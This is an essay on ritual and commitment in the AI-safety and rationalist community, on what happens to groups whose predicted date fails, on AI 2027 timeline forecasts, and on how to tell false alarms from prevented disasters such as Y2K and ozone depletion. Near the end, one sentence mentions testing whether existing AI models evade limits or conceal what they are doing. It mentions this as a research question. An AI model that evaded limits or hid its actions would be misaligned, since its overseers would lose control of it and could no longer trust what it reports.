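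In 2024 the exercise became a role-playing game, with generals and a Petrov, and only people who had signed up took part. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Pace, 2024) explains that the decision to launch was meant to be an interesting choice "rather than a performative ritual". In 2025 there was no button, and Arnold instead adapted the candlelit ceremony for the website. *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* notes that people had found it disorienting not to know whether they were playing a game or joining a sacred ritual in which others would judge them.

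### The case against ritual

The sharpest criticism of Petrov Day came from a commenter on Ruby's post, who pointed out that Petrov was a kind of conscientious objector who went against what the system and his duty required. On LessWrong all the social pressure was against pressing the button, so people who left it alone were doing what was expected. Ruby answered that the day could also celebrate people who refrained from destroying things, including leaders who held back in the Cuban missile crisis. Restraint is reasonable to celebrate, but celebrating it doesn't train people to resist their own group. An AI researcher deciding whether to report a problem that colleagues want to ignore would need that training more.

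Ritual may also give people the feeling of having acted. In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton used "ritualism" to mean giving up on a goal but still following the approved procedure. He was thinking less of ceremonies than of ordinary routines, such as those of an official who follows every rule and no longer asks what the rules are for. When this happens to a whole organisation, sociologists call it goal displacement. A campaigner could likewise go to every meeting and sign every letter without expecting any of it to reduce the danger. Benford's disarmament activists, who had come to rely on duty, would be especially prone to this.

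Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In a 2014 paper, Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found that people who had made a small public gesture for a cause, such as wearing a pin, were no more likely to give substantial help afterwards than people who had made none. People who had made the gesture in private helped more. The researchers suggest that a public gesture already satisfies the wish to look good to others. But the experiments involved small favours to charities, which are a different kind of act from an evening of singing with people one works with all year.

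The most serious objection is that commitment mechanisms penalize doubt by design. A sign of loyalty is informative only if disloyal people find it hard to give. Iannaccone's strict church gets rid of free riders, but it also loses people who are only half convinced. In a movement that estimates risks, these may be the people who would have noticed a mistake. A community can also penalize doubt without planning to. Someone who shares a house with rationalists and works at an AI safety office, as Heninger did, could lose friends, a home and an income by falling out with one community. This resembles Kanter's "investment", although nobody has signed over any property.

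Heninger's case is also evidence of tolerance for dissent, since people there wanted to hear a dissenter's opinion. LessWrong's staff published harsh criticism of Petrov Day, conceded much of it and eventually dropped the button. A community that punished all doubt would not have done this. But criticising a holiday is easier than telling colleagues that the danger they have built their careers on is small.

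Some critics go further and treat the whole outlook as a religion. The philosopher Émile Torres has called a group of ideologies that includes rationalism and effective altruism "a new, secular religion" and considers it dangerous. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if this makes a community a religion, there is nothing wrong with religion. Neither the resemblance to religion nor Brennan's reply shows whether the rituals make people's judgement worse.

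### The case for ritual

Ruby's defence is that rituals and traditions "are what keep people true to their values". People who work on a danger for decades get almost no feedback, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether or not their work helped. They may give up for that reason alone, even if the work is worth doing. Regular gatherings can replace some of the encouragement that visible results give in other jobs. Durkheim and Collins would expect this to work as long as the gatherings continue.

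In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gave a second defence, based more on knowledge than on emotion. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe argued that public ceremonies produce common knowledge, which people need when each will act only if the others do.

Suppose every engineer at a company privately thinks a project is too dangerous. If they all refuse to work on it, the company will drop it, but anyone who refuses alone will lose their job. If losing the job would be twice as bad for each engineer as ending the project would be good, refusing is worthwhile only for those who think there is more than a two-thirds chance that the others will join in. Sending each engineer a private memo about the danger wouldn't give them that confidence, because they couldn't tell how the others had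 reacted. A meeting where they all see one another's reactions could. Chwe noted that people often hold ceremonies in circles facing inwards, where everyone can see everyone else. The Petrov Day table with its candles has the same arrangement.

Chwe's argument can also support the critics. If people sing partly because of social pressure, everyone sees the others singing and may overestimate how much they believe. The ceremony can then create a shared but false impression that the whole group is convinced, which keeps doubters quiet.

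### Telling them apart

Organisers could check this easily, since those in Boston and the Bay Area already send out surveys after Solstice. They could ask people anonymously how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they think the average answer will be. If the guesses are close to the real average, and closer than those of similar people who stayed at home, the ceremony is spreading accurate knowledge of what others believe. If people guess that the others are much more worried than they are themselves, the ceremony is hiding people's doubts from one another.

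Merton's ritualism would show up in what members do during the rest of the year. The critics would have a good case if attendance stayed steady while donations, research and political work declined, or if people kept to a method after seeing it fail. Their case would be stronger if members who publicly lowered their estimate of the danger lost friends or jobs more often than those who raised it. Defenders would need to show that people who take part stay in the work longer than similar people who don't, and are at least as willing to abandon a project that isn't working.

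Comparing people who attend a ceremony with people who don't would exaggerate its benefits, because the most committed members are the most likely to come. A fairer test would use a ceremony with too few places. The organisers would allocate the last tickets by lottery, then ask both winners and losers two years later what they are working on. A clear difference would be evidence that the ceremony affects commitment, but not that it lowers the risk. The ritual would help to lower the risk if it kept people doing research that makes AI safer, but it could equally keep them doing work that has no effect or does harm.

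## What happens to a group when its predicted date passes

Rituals can keep people committed to a belief that nobody can check, but when a prediction has a date, everyone can see the next day whether it came true. Sociologists call the visible failure of a prediction disconfirmation, and the best-known account of it is about a small group near Chicago.

### Dorothy Martin's group

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Two of them, Charles and Lillian Laughead, helped spread the warning. Charles, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, lost his job that December for trying too hard to convert people.

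The believers gathered at Martin's house on 20 December. They had removed all metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". Martin repeatedly told everyone to hurry into the back yard, but no saucer came, and some people gave up and left. Early the next morning she received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The remaining believers took this "Christmas message" to the newspapers and said they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping the saucers were only late.

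The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group along with paid observers, pretended to believe, and later described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In their account, the group avoided publicity and showed little interest in converts until the prediction failed, and then eagerly sought both.

Their explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. People try to reduce it by changing a belief or an action, or by finding a way to reconcile them. A man who has lost his job over a predicted flood can't undo the loss when the flood doesn't come, so he looks for ways to go on believing. New converts help, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

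Festinger and colleagues expected this reaction only under five conditions:

- The believers are deeply convinced.
- They have taken important steps that are hard to undo.
- The prediction is specific enough to fail.
- The evidence that it has failed is undeniable.
- The believers have support from one another.

### The case against the book

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that every major claim in the book is false. He read Festinger's research papers after a university library unsealed them, and compared them with UFO magazines of the time.

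The group had been looking for converts for months. In April and May 1954 Martin wrote down messages in which aliens told her to find followers and "spread the news". In August Charles Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book none of them printed the letter, but the magazine Roundhouse ran it in September and a second letter in October. Before the flood date, Laughead and others tried to win over five teenage boys who visited the house, and Festinger and Schachter themselves noted "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

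The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the new zeal. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger and colleagues could call the lecture a response to failure. Some of Kelly's own examples of early recruiting date from 18 and 19 December and could be read the same way. The messages and letters from the spring and summer can't be, and they are enough to show that the group wanted converts from the start.

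Kelly's evidence is strongest on the researchers' interference, because their own notes record it. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. When the saucers failed to arrive, Martin first produced a message to explain their absence. Riecken mocked it and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not afford to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write a different message, the Christmas message.

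Liz Williams, a paid observer for the study, invented a dream about being rescued from a flood and pretended to receive messages from space. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to stop the investigation. Because of this interference, the study cannot show how believers react when observers don't influence them.

The evidence about what the believers thought afterwards is less conclusive. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting, and the group soon scattered. But Martin was also facing threats to put her in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting a claim that Charles was insane. Festinger and colleagues blamed these troubles for the end of the group, and the effect of the troubles is hard to separate from that of the failed prediction.

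In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly calls Martin's statement a recantation, but both remarks could equally be attempts to save the prophecy by changing its meaning. If so, neither of them continued trying. Martin went on to teach as Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which neither describe nor defend the prediction.

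In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas replies that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their general belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly does not count this as persistence. Festinger and colleagues never expected disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity, so by their own standard only belief in Martin's specific prophecy should count.

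Gulyas also thinks that the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly suggests. This seems right, since the theory rests mainly on laboratory experiments. In the most famous one, published in 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. Those who received one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable, supposedly because such a small payment did not justify the lie.

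The experiments have problems too. In 2024, researchers at 39 laboratories tested almost 4,900 people in a related experiment. Writing an essay against their own opinion changed people's views, but the change was no larger when they felt free to refuse, although the theory predicts that it would be. These results matter much more for the theory than what happened in Martin's group.

### Twenty dates in Montana

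Researchers have looked for a burst of recruiting in other disappointed groups and have mostly not found one. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, describes a Pentecostal group that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied. About 135 members spent 42 days in fallout shelters awaiting a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had been victorious, and they all said yes. They decided that God had been testing their faith. The group made no extra effort to convert anyone, although reporters were watching throughout.

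The Jehovah's Witnesses attached great importance to 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 study found that failed predictions reduced their recruiting, and in 1989 Richard Singelenberg found the same among Dutch Witnesses after 1975. *How Prophecy Succeeds* argues that the Witnesses changed their dates mostly because their understanding of biblical chronology changed, and that they use prophecy more to discern God's plan than to predict the future. This may describe the organisation's teaching well, but if Singelenberg is right, many ordinary members had treated 1975 as a prediction.

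*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a small sect in Missoula, Montana, that had broken away from the main Baha'i faith. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. By 1995, he and a younger colleague, Neal Chase, had set twenty dates for the apocalypse or for lesser disasters leading up to it.

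Before the first date, members built and stocked shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets about nuclear preparedness. When the war didn't come, Jensen told them to teach "as you never have before" and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took any. Recruiting stopped and attendance at meetings fell sharply. Leaders can react to the same failure in the opposite way from their followers. Jensen, and later Chase, behaved much as Festinger's theory predicts, giving interviews and sending press releases as far as the Vatican.

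Jensen and Chase explained the failures in at least seven ways:

- The event had happened spiritually.
- It had happened physically, but in an unexpected form.
- They had miscalculated the date.
- The date was a prediction based on research, and not a prophecy from God.
- They had a duty to warn people even if they were unsure.
- God had granted a reprieve.
- The date had been a test of faith.

Chase predicted a nuclear attack on New York for November 1992. When terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with ordinary explosives three months later, he used a verse from the Book of Daniel to argue that he had been right. In 1994, after several more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

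Members gradually stopped relying on the dates. In 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to hit the earth, they hardly prepared and offered excuses in advance, for instance that the comet might be another test or that Jensen was "only a man". In the 1990s, people who had lived through earlier failures were the least likely to take a new date seriously. "I think we're immune to it now," a former officer of the group said.

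The sect survived but stayed small. It probably never had more than 200 members, and in 1994 it had 66 in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. Its branches in Wyoming and Arkansas had disbanded after 1980. People who left later usually gave other reasons, such as disputes over doctrine or interference in their private lives.

Most of Jensen's remaining followers still believed in his mission, but they no longer built shelters or warned the public. If one of the later dates had been right, they would have been less ready for it than they were in 1980. This is discouraging for any movement that wants people to prepare for a real danger.

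### Do groups usually survive?

Melton argued that groups generally survive a failed date because members also share a wider set of beliefs and close friendships, which the failure seldom destroys. He thought outsiders give too much weight to the prediction. In his account, a group recovers partly by "spiritualizing" the prophecy, or deciding that the event did happen but was invisible. Members also meet to pray, sing and encourage one another, so the rituals that built their commitment help to repair it.

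The Millerites are Melton's best-known example. On 22 October 1844, a group of them waited until midnight for Christ to return, in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York. The next morning, Edson set out to comfort other believers. On the way, he concluded that Miller had found the right date but the wrong event, and that Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven on that date. Nobody could check this claim, and it became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than twenty million members.

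The Seventh-day Adventist Church eventually grew large, but its success is weak evidence about what happened to most Millerites. Melton puts the number of Millerites at about 50,000, and the Seventh-day Adventists had only about 3,500 members when they formally organised in 1863. Miller admitted his error. Other believers kept a general faith in Christ's return or chose new dates, such as 1854, but each new date attracted fewer people.

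The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the literature in 1999 and agreed that many groups survive, but he warned against relying on Martin's group because so many of its members were researchers. Kelly (2025), by contrast, argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that groups in the published cases most often die out. He also argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, drawing conclusions only from groups that lasted long enough to be studied.

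Suppose a hundred groups set dates and twenty survive the failed prediction. The survivors go on meeting and publishing, so scholars hear of fifteen of them. Most of the other eighty dissolve before anyone writes about them, so scholars hear of only five. The literature then contains twenty groups, of which fifteen survived, and a reader would put the survival rate at 75 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

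Kelly also found errors in the cases scholars did record. Melton discussed five groups as examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of them fell apart immediately, one lost a large share of its members and the fate of another cannot be verified, which leaves one clear survivor. Both Melton and Dawson counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson also included a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, even though it no longer existed according to his own source.

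The recount undermines the claim that groups usually survive. It is weaker support for the claim that failed prophecies cause groups to break up, because testing that requires a comparison with similar groups that never set a date. Local UFO groups in the 1950s often lasted only a few months, so Martin's might have dissolved soon anyway. The fairest cases are groups that researchers joined before the date, when they couldn't know the outcome. Two of these were Martin's group, which scattered within weeks, and Jensen's, which was still meeting sixteen years later.

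### Where the prophecy comes from

Kelly thinks the source of a prophecy helps explain the difference. Groups do better after a failure if they based the date on an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than if they relied on a leader's psychic powers or personal revelations.

A likely reason is that the first kind of group has someone else to blame. A believer who decided that Miller had miscalculated could still trust the Bible and look for a better interpreter, whereas Martin's followers had little reason to trust her next message if those about the flood were wrong. Jensen claimed a personal revelation, but he and Chase drew their dates from scripture and used this as a defence. "We simply interpret what is already there in the Bible," Chase said.

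A group's size could explain some of the same pattern. The Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses had thousands of members, so they could lose most of them and still continue, while a circle of thirty could not. There are too few reliable cases to separate the two explanations.

Belief in UFOs and psychic messages was also common in Martin and the Laugheads' circles, which helped them keep that wider belief when they stopped promoting the prophecy. A disappointed Millerite might have gone back to an ordinary church in much the same way.

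### Forecasts given as probabilities

Most forecasters of advanced AI don't claim certainty about a date, so the passing of a single year cannot refute them the way 22 October 1844 refuted Miller. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that describes how AI could learn to do all the work of programmers, and then far surpass humans at everything, during 2027.

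Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode), but their median dates, by which they thought the chance had reached 50 per cent, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI (roughly, AI that can do nearly everything human experts can) a 15 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, and smaller chances in each later year. The median is the end of 2028. The mode is 2027, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

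After AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that the articles exaggerated the change by comparing the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one, but conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

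The authors had drawn this distinction at the start, although it could look like one of Chase's explanations after the fact. On the day of publication, one of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. They had kept 2027 because it was still his mode "and because it would be annoying to change". The post suggested reading the scenario as a fast one, at roughly the 80th percentile. But the authors also chose the title, which reaches far more people than a blog post.

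AI Futures Project has also published past forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The table shows the year by which each gave AGI a 50 per cent chance.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

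In 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the original scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

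The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They admit that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 per cent chance.

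The AI forecasters changed their dates before those dates arrived, moving them both earlier and later, and published numbers showing how wrong they had been. Nobody can call *AI 2027* a failed prophecy yet, because 2027 hasn't begun. A sceptic may still see a resemblance to Montana, where Jensen and Chase also kept issuing new dates with disclaimers, but those two did so after old dates had failed and never conceded a real mistake.

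Probabilities could still become an excuse if no outcome ever counted against the person who gave them. Comparing forecasters is one way to prevent this. Suppose one gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another gives it 10 per cent. Its arrival by then is five times as likely on the first forecast as on the second, while its failure to arrive is 1.8 times as likely on the second (90 per cent against 50). One missed date is therefore modest evidence against the bolder forecaster, though several misses on separate questions would add up. The November forecast is also riskier than the original one because it now gives 2027 as the probable year for the milestone. If that year passes without the milestone and without a deliberate slowdown, the miss will count more heavily against the forecasters.

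People who act on such forecasts may react differently from those who make them, because a forecaster can change a number, but someone who has left university or spent their savings because of a date cannot easily undo that. Festinger and colleagues thought such people would hold the belief more tightly, but Jensen's followers mostly kept the belief and stopped acting on it. To find out which happens in the AI safety movement, researchers would need to ask members before the end of 2027 what they expect and what they have given up for it, then ask the same people, including those who have left, again a year or two later.

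## Telling a false alarm from a disaster that was prevented

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it in time. Dorothy Martin credited her followers with preventing the flood she had predicted. The engineers who repaired computers before the year 2000 had a much better case for saying they had prevented a disaster.

People who doubt a new warning often argue that it resembles religious prophecy, or that earlier warnings about technology didn't come true, instead of examining the danger itself.

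### The resemblance to religion

The best-known comparison is *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), in which the religion scholar Robert Geraci found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics and AI. The writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people upload their minds into machines, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees that the new world will come.

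Later critics apply the comparison to fears as well as hopes. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, builds on Geraci and compares predictions of AI doom with earlier predictions of the end of the world. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces much speculation about AI to religious longing and science fiction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in a September 2024 search. They judged many of the claims bold and unsubstantiated, and concluded that the predicted futures can be neither proved nor disproved.

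Geraci's elements fit people who look forward to advanced AI better than people who fear it, since the elements include a purified body, which nobody expects after extinction. But even a close fit would count against a warning only if false warnings fit more often than true ones. Anyone who correctly warned of human extinction would have to describe a total disaster that strikes everyone, and call it imminent if it were near, so true and false warnings share these features. Dates taken from scripture and promises that only believers will survive are more suspicious, because it is hard to see how evidence about the world could lead anyone to them, but most warnings about AI contain neither.

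Brennan, replying to Torres, argues that the two sides really disagree about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who believe that AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change.

### How much a movement's existence proves

The same reasoning applies to the existence of a movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have imagined 1,000 technological threats and that 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are real. Movements form around 80 per cent of the real threats and 20 per cent of the unreal ones. That makes 40 movements about real threats and 190 about unreal ones, so a threat with a movement has a 17 per cent chance of being real. Knowing that a movement exists more than triples the probability that the threat is real, but it is still probably unreal.

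If people enjoy stories of doom and 40 per cent of unreal threats attract a movement, there are 380 mistaken movements, and the probability that a movement's threat is real is only about 10 per cent. At 80 per cent, that probability falls back to 5 per cent, and the existence of a movement is no evidence about the threat. A movement would count against the threat only if people organised more readily around unreal dangers than real ones. A critic who shows that doom movements are common has therefore given a reason to ignore the movement and examine the danger directly, but not a reason to think the danger is unreal.

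Nobody knows what percentage of warnings are false alarms. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a minor or non-existent risk. It classified only four as false alarms, but the science was still unsettled in some of the others, and critics had chosen all 88. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) notes that in most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings, nobody acted on the warning. The cases were selected for that reason, so they can't show how often warnings are right. The reports also deal mostly with particular hazards to health and the environment, which are easier to study than the collapse of civilisation.

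### The record of failed predictions

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor set out the second argument in April 2026, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Since the First World War, people in Western countries have expected technology to destroy civilisation through bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution, exhausted resources, global warming and now AI. Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way:

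1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. The arguments are looser, but the careful writers state their caveats.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread a simpler story without the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

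Landau-Taylor thinks the weak point in these warnings is the step from "possible in principle" to "soon". He grants that each warning should be judged on its technical merits, but thinks the public's appetite for such stories is a reason to demand a complete argument.

The list of failures mixes several kinds of outcome. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived, so Baldwin was wrong. People have also said that a large nuclear war would end civilisation, but that prediction is untested because no such war has happened.

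In other cases people acted on the warning. Landau-Taylor writes that industry was quite capable of solving pollution, but that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory in the 1970s. Companies could have installed filters earlier but mostly hadn't. In 1936 Merton described predictions that fail because people hear them and change their behaviour. He called them suicidal prophecies, though they are now usually called self-defeating prophecies.

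A predicted disaster happens only when the danger is real and the response is inadequate. If it doesn't happen, the danger may have been unreal or people may have prevented the disaster, and this ambiguity is the source of the preparedness paradox. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the response prevented the disaster, so the claim is weak without evidence that the response worked.

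The historical record also can't settle how large the risk of human extinction was, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived. This limits what we can conclude from Landau-Taylor's opening observation that civilisation has not been destroyed so far. We can check forecasts of lesser disasters against the record. People would have noticed the worldwide famines that some campaigners expected in the 1970s, so their absence does count against those forecasts.

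### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, some people feared that power, transport and banking would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending on repairs at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates reached $500 billion. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at £20 billion.

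The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before 1 January 2000 that most of the work on the Y2K bug was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points to countries that did little to prepare and had few problems. Pozdniakov and Umpleby make a similar comparison between the United States and Russia in *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*.

| Place | Preparation | Result |
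|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Late Medicare payments, double-billing by some card companies, a spy satellite working below capacity |
| Australia | About A$12 billion | Minor faults, such as a bus ticket machine with the wrong date |
| Italy | Official body first met in February 1999; repairs only to critical systems | No serious disruption |
| Russia | Little until late 1999 | No serious disruption |

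If the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, countries that seemed to have done few of them, such as Italy and Russia, should have suffered one. The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how much these countries depended on computers. Late starters did more in the last two months than anyone realised, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier, and some set their clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their own plants abroad and pressed the host countries to prepare. Many organisations also switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty that night.

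These explanations work well for Russia, where Pozdniakov and Umpleby found few computerised business systems and few embedded systems (chips built into other equipment). Russia therefore had little that could break, which makes it a poor test of what happens when nobody repairs anything. The explanations work less well for Italy, a rich country full of computers. Quiggin also asks why Australia shouldn't have copied the Italians if waiting for others to develop the tools was so effective.

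American small businesses are a better comparison, because they operated in the same economy as the large companies that had prepared. Surveys had shown that many were not ready, but few reported failures. The president's council on the problem replied that firms don't report faults they can fix quickly, and that over 70 per cent of companies had already experienced faults before the date, almost all unnoticed by the public. Quiggin takes this as support for "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

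Governments also underreported incidents. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had listed none on an official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) includes faults in heart monitors and defibrillators in Malaysia, and railway ticket counters in Mongolia that failed but were running again the same day. Underreporting could have hidden thousands of faults like these, but not a national power failure.

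The fear of general collapse had depended mostly on embedded chips, which nobody could reprogram in time. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. These results are stronger evidence of a false alarm than the quiet night itself, because they did not depend on how much anyone had repaired.

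Tests also found real faults. An American missile warning system malfunctioned when engineers turned its clocks forward, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin accepted in *Y2K* that the repairs had mattered for systems that depend on exact dates, but objected that organisations without such systems had checked everything, even microwave ovens. A software engineer replied in the comments that his team had found problems that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland.

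Warnings that the year 2000 bug would make society collapse were therefore a false alarm, but warnings about particular systems were correct. No one knows how much of the money spent on the bug was wasted. Slate reported in 2009 that no government, company or university had looked into it since the Senate committee, which avoided the question in its own report.

Quiggin thinks people had little reason to be sceptical at the time. A manager who waited for faults could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. Ordering a full check carried almost no risk, because the manager could credit the check if nothing happened.

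### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified.

There is only one atmosphere, so we cannot observe how the ozone layer would have changed if ozone-destroying chemicals had never been regulated. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated that case in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, assuming that production of the chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics holds steady until about 2053 and then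 falls almost to zero within five years. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and *It's official*, a blog post about the study, notes that the simulation does not include their effect on sea surface temperature. Newman and colleagues also assumed that nobody would ever have acted to limit CFCs, which is more doubtful than their physics. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and other governments would probably have acted once the damage became obvious. The estimate therefore exaggerates the treaty's effect, and the campaigners' effect even more.

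Even so, the case that the danger was real is very strong, because it rests on more than the simulation. Chemists showed in the laboratory how chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, so some of the harm occurred before governments agreed on the treaty.

The atmosphere then changed as the theory predicted. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A single small hole is weak evidence of recovery, since WMO (2025) attributes the low ozone loss of 2024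 partly to natural variation. The fall in the chemicals is better evidence, because they last for decades and weather cannot remove them.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

The most direct test is to compare people who acted on the warning with people who ignored it but were equally exposed to the danger. This is possible when failures stay local, as most computer faults do, but not when a catastrophe is global.

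Measurements can partly make up for this if researchers break the warning into separate claims. Nobody can prove that tropical ozone would have collapsed in 2058, but scientists could check the chemistry, the amount of chlorine and the early losses. Bareis and colleagues are right that nobody can now prove or disprove a whole scenario in which AI escapes human control, but researchers can test whether existing models evade limits or conceal what they are doing. It is harder to test claims about how a much more capable system would behave and when someone will build it, including the step from "possible" to "soon" that Landau-Taylor distrusts.

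Small failures and near misses are a third source of evidence, and their absence can be evidence too. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of year 2000 failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to process later dates. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, and Quiggin argued that this alone should have made people doubt that 2000 would be much worse. His argument holds for organisations that hadn't yet made their repairs, but is weaker for the rest.

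The false alarm Petrov dealt with in 1983 doesn't show how close the world came to war, because an optimist can say that the safeguards worked and a pessimist can say that one officer happened to be sensible. Suppose there were twelve such alarms during the Cold War. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one launch was about 22 per cent, but if each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it was about 1 per cent. To choose between these figures, historians have to find out what stopped each alarm and how many further checks it would have had to pass before anyone fired a missile.

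## When survival of the organisation replaces its purpose

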